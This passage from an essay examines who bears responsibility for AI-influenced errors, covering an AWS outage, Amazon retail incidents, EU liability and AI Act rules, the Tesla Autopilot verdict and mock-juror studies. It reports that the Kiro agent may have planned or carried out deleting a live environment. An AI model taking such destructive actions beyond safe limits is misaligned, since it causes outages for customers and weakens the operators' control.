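If the engineer saw a clear plan to delete the environment, thought it reasonable and clicked "yes", the engineer shares responsibility for the outage, but the decision could still have been AI-influenced.

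AWS could also repeat the event, which a hospital can't do with a patient. Suppose it builds a copy of the environment with the same fault and has engineers do the task 20 times with Kiro and 20 times by hand. If the environment is deleted in 12 of the runs with Kiro (60%) and one of the runs by hand (5%), at least (60 − 5) / 60, or 92%, of the deletions made with Kiro would be AI-influenced. If it were deleted in ten of the runs by hand (50%), the minimum would fall to (60 − 50) / 60, or 17%. Twenty runs of each kind would give only rough estimates, and AWS would have to use the version of Kiro from December, but the results would be better evidence than either side has published.

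AWS probably holds most of the other evidence. It reviews incidents through an internal process called Correction of Error, and the Financial Times reported that an internal review of this outage exists. Until somebody publishes the review, readers have to choose between the accounts of anonymous employees and that of a company that, as GeekWire points out, sells agentic tools like these.

After the outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems and gave staff more training. The Decoder argues that the timing of these measures casts doubt on the claim of simple user error. The measures are weak evidence about Kiro's role, because a second reviewer would also catch a deletion that an engineer had thought of alone. They are better evidence about AWS's responsibility, because if a missing approval step let one person's mistake take down a service, the organisation that left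 the step out contributed to the outage, whether the plan came from Kiro or the engineer.

Developers were also under pressure to use the tools. In *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, Jacobs mentions a reported company goal for 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. This target makes it harder to treat the engineer's choice of tool as purely personal, though it doesn't show that anyone used Kiro carelessly in December.

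### "Unrelated to AI"

Amazon's retail website had a separate series of outages in March 2026, and the dispute over them shows how differently the word "cause" can be used. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. In the same statement, Amazon said the cause was "unrelated to AI" because its systems had allowed a user's error to have a broader impact than it should have.

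Amazon's explanation covers why the damage spread, but it doesn't settle whether AI influenced the original mistake. Without the AI, the engineer might have found the right procedure, or might have followed the same outdated wiki.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that an internal Amazon document for a meeting about the outages originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before the meeting. Fortune (2026) attributes a similar account to CNBC. An outsider can't tell whether the deletion was a cover-up or the correction of a claim that the evidence didn't support. If incident reviews kept every draft, with a reason for each change in the stated cause, even a sceptical reader could check why the cause had changed.

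The remedy is also disputed. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing such a rule. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* objects that the rule would add work for a team that had just lost many members, as Amazon had reportedly laid off more than 30,000 people since October 2025. If these reports are accurate, Amazon would be adding the missing check but risking that reviewers lack the time to do it.

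### Who should answer for it?

Suppose investigators establish everything that happened. They would still disagree about who should take the blame or bear the cost.

Traditionally, whoever makes the final decision is responsible for it. This rule is clear in advance and gives at least one person a strong reason to check. Tesla relies on it when drivers crash while using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and Amazon's phrase "user error" has a similar effect.

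A person can have the final decision without being in a position to make it well. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* gives the example of a junior doctor in a busy emergency department. By ordinary negligence standards, she is at fault if a specialist would have made the right decision. Yet her department told her to use the AI system and trust it, and gave her little time. Overruling it may feel to her like overruling a senior colleague on the phone. A defender of the rule could reply that these conditions justify judging her by what a doctor with her training, time and information could have done, but don't justify excusing final decision-makers in general. That seems right, though it works only if somebody recorded her working conditions.

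The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish is more suspicious of the rule. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the people who operate automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

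Some people who are nearest to an accident do deserve the blame, such as a driver who takes his eyes off the road to look for his phone. If every operator could claim to be a scapegoat, operators would have less reason to pay attention. Elish's idea is consistent with this if it applies only to people who are blamed for more than they could control, because the driver could have kept looking at the road. Whether it applies to the AWS engineer depends on facts that nobody has published, such as whether the engineer knew how much the account could do and whether Kiro displayed its plan.

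This suggests assigning responsibility according to control. The people who decide what an AI may do, when it runs and who checks it would answer for those decisions, even if someone else took the final action. In the AWS case, attention would move from the engineer to whoever granted the permissions and whoever allowed changes without a second approval.

But control is often spread across many people, and the principle could let people escape responsibility by avoiding control. A hospital that never monitors how its doctors use an AI might say that it had no control over them. To prevent this, the principle must also cover control that a party could and should have exercised. The hospital could have kept logs and made someone responsible for the AI, so not doing so counts against it. Deciding what a party should have done brings back the arguments about fault that the appeal to control had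 seemed to avoid. Even so, the principle is the most useful starting point after a governance breakdown, because it doesn't let an organisation benefit from the gaps it left.

New Zealand has had a no-fault scheme for personal injuries since 1974, so an injured patient's compensation doesn't depend on whether an AI misled her doctor or the doctor would have made the mistake anyway. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* describes how the scheme handles medical injuries. A patient can't sue for damages, but she can claim for an injury that wasn't a necessary part or ordinary consequence of the treatment, taking her underlying condition into account. Claims handlers collect the evidence, and she receives a written decision that she can appeal. The money comes from a levy on people in work and from general taxation.

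Such schemes are expensive because more people can claim. New Zealand narrowed its scheme in 1992 by requiring patients to demonstrate medical error. Dropping that requirement in 2005 increased both access to compensation and the cost. Critics argue that a hospital that doesn't fear being sued has less reason to prevent errors. Supporters reply that people who don't fear a lawsuit report their mistakes more readily, and explain and apologise to patients. More open reporting would be particularly valuable for AI-influenced errors, since so much depends on what a doctor remembers thinking. But no-fault payment doesn't guarantee open reporting, because a doctor may still fear her employer or her professional body. The hospital also still has to work out what to fix.

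### What European law does about missing evidence

When compensation depends on a product being defective, the injured person usually has to prove the defect and the harm it caused, while the manufacturer has most of the evidence. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is meant to correct this imbalance. It covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by the same date. The old rules still apply to products already on the market by then.

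Suppose a patient believes that a hospital's AI missed her tumour. She sues the manufacturer and presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

The patient has to prove that the AI was defective and that the defect caused her injury. The court presumes the causal link if the product was defective and the injury is of a kind that typically results from such a defect. It can also presume the defect, the link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and she shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. For example, it might try to show that the radiologist would have missed the tumour without the AI, and it could use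 the unaided baseline that a hospital collects to improve safety as evidence.

A disclosure order doesn't help if nobody kept a log. The directive partly addresses this with another presumption, which applies when a product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The directive's preamble mentions products without a legally required logging function.

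The directive also changes what happens when a person and a product both contribute to an injury. A manufacturer owes the patient the same amount even if a third party, such as her doctor, also made a mistake, although it may be able to recover some of the money from that party under national law. If the patient was also at fault, the court can reduce the payment.

The Product Liability Directive applies to manufacturers and others in the supply chain. A claim that a hospital used an AI carelessly still depends on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive with presumptions for fault-based claims, but withdrew it in 2025. The Product Liability Directive also mostly excludes losses like those of a business that can't open Cost Explorer for 13 hours, because it compensates people for injury, property damage and loss of data.

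The EU's AI Act is supposed to create some of the missing evidence. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Those using the systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

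The logs will help to show what a system did, but not necessarily what the person thought before seeing the output, because the Act has no general requirement to record a first judgement. Six months is also a short time to keep logs when a missed cancer may take years to appear.

Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities. These include incidents in which a system leads to serious harm "directly or indirectly", so the duty to report still applies when a human decision comes between the output and the injury. The European Commission's draft guidance from September 2025 gives examples of indirect harm in which people act on an AI's wrong output, such as a doctor who relies on a faulty analysis. The provider must report once it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after learning of the incident, or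 ten days if someone has died. Makers of AI medical devices instead report most incidents under existing medical device rules.

"Reasonable likelihood" is a much lower standard than proof that the person would have decided correctly alone. This makes sense for an early warning, but any later count of the reports will include some independent errors. The Act also requires providers to inform the authorities before altering a system in ways that could affect the investigation. Otherwise, a provider could destroy the best evidence of a fault by fixing it.

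### How one jury divided the fault

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was severely injured.

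In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that McGee wasn't a defendant, because he had already settled with the victims, and describes his distraction as a but-for cause of the crash. Tesla had argued that he was wholly to blame because the law and the owner's manual required him to stay in control. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs' lawyers argued that Tesla should have limited Autopilot to the big roads it was designed for, and that the car had detected the Tahoe but failed to warn McGee.

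McGee's inattention and Autopilot's failings could both have been necessary for the crash. If so, they would score equally on the formal measures, so the 67/33 split must reflect something else, presumably the jury's view of how badly each party had behaved. The jury also didn't have to decide whether McGee's error was AI-influenced, which would have meant asking whether he would have reached for the phone in a car without Autopilot. Some drivers do, but a driver who believes the car is monitoring the road has less reason to wait.

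The damages Tesla owes also don't match its share of responsibility. The jury found Tesla one-third responsible. Electrek (2026) puts Tesla's part at $43 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages. If the $43 million is a third of the compensatory damages, the jury valued the victims' losses at about $130 million. Tesla therefore owes far more than the whole loss, because punitive damages are meant to punish and deter.

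The evidence nearly didn't reach the court. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car automatically sent Tesla a "collision snapshot", a record of what its cameras had detected, and then marked its own copy for deletion. A Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company had probably deleted the copy on its central database too. For years, Tesla said it didn't have the data. In 2024, the plaintiffs recovered the car's computer from the police, and a hacker they had enlisted found the snapshot data within minutes of opening a copy of the computer's contents. Tesla later acknowledged that the data had been on its servers all along. Judge Beth Bloom did not find sufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data intentionally, but ordered the company to repay what the plaintiffs had spent retrieving it.

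Each side then claimed that the data proved its case. The data showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away, or about 1.9 seconds at 62 mph, and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, or about 1.3 seconds. Tesla said that McGee would have had time to react if he had been paying attention. The plaintiffs said that the car should have warned him. A warning at 170 feet would have given McGee, who was looking for his phone, less than two seconds to look up, understand and brake. It might not have prevented the crash, though even a little braking could have made it less severe. An attentive driver might have noticed the end of the road before the car detected the Tahoe. The data are good evidence of what the system did, but they can't show what McGee would have done after a warning or in another car.

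A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told the Washington Post that the dispute over the data had probably affected the verdict significantly. If so, some of Tesla's 33% may reflect how it handled the evidence rather than what Autopilot did. Missing data can also help a company. In a 2023 trial in California, survivors of another fatal crash blamed an Autopilot defect, and Tesla replied that there was no evidence the driver had switched the system on. Fortune (2023) reports that the jury sided with Tesla.

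In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the Miami verdict, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In September, the victims' side responded that the driver was misled about how safe Autopilot was and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla was still arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect in the car (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). These positions aren't exact opposites, because a misled driver can also be reckless.

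Outside groups are using the appeal to argue about responsibility in general. A manufacturers' association objects that the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). The manufacturers are defending the rule that whoever makes the final decision is responsible, while the lawyers want responsibility to fall on whoever controls the design.

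### How mock jurors judge doctors

Because one verdict can't show how juries usually treat people who rely on AI, researchers have given members of the public invented malpractice cases and varied the AI's advice.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably if she accepted it. When the AI recommended non-standard care, rejecting the advice and providing standard care did not protect her in the same way. People seemed to consider both whether the treatment was normal and whether the doctor had followed the AI.

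If real jurors think this way, a doctor has a legal reason to follow an AI even when she doubts it. Holding the final decision-maker responsible should make people check more carefully, but here it could encourage them to defer to the AI.

In a later experiment, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), participants judged a radiologist who had overlooked a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They were more likely to side with the patient if the AI had found the abnormality than if it had missed it too. Telling them how often the AI made mistakes tended to shift their judgments in the radiologist's favor.

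A concern with AI influence would suggest almost the reverse. If the AI also missed the cancer, its false reassurance may have caused the radiologist's error, yet participants were more lenient towards her than when the AI was right. They may have taken the AI's success as proof that the cancer was visible, just as a circled tumour persuades a reviewer that anyone would have seen it. The AI's error rate is relevant because an AI that raises many false alarms will also flag some tumours that competent radiologists miss.

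These participants read short descriptions and answered alone. Real jurors hear opposing experts for days and then deliberate together, so the size of the effects in court is unknown. The direction of the effects still matters for record-keeping. A reviewer needs a log showing that the AI marked the tumour to establish that the radiologist rejected correct advice, but a patient's lawyer would show the same log to a jury. A hospital worried about lawsuits therefore has a reason to keep fewer logs, unless the law makes a missing log worse for the hospital than an embarrassing one.
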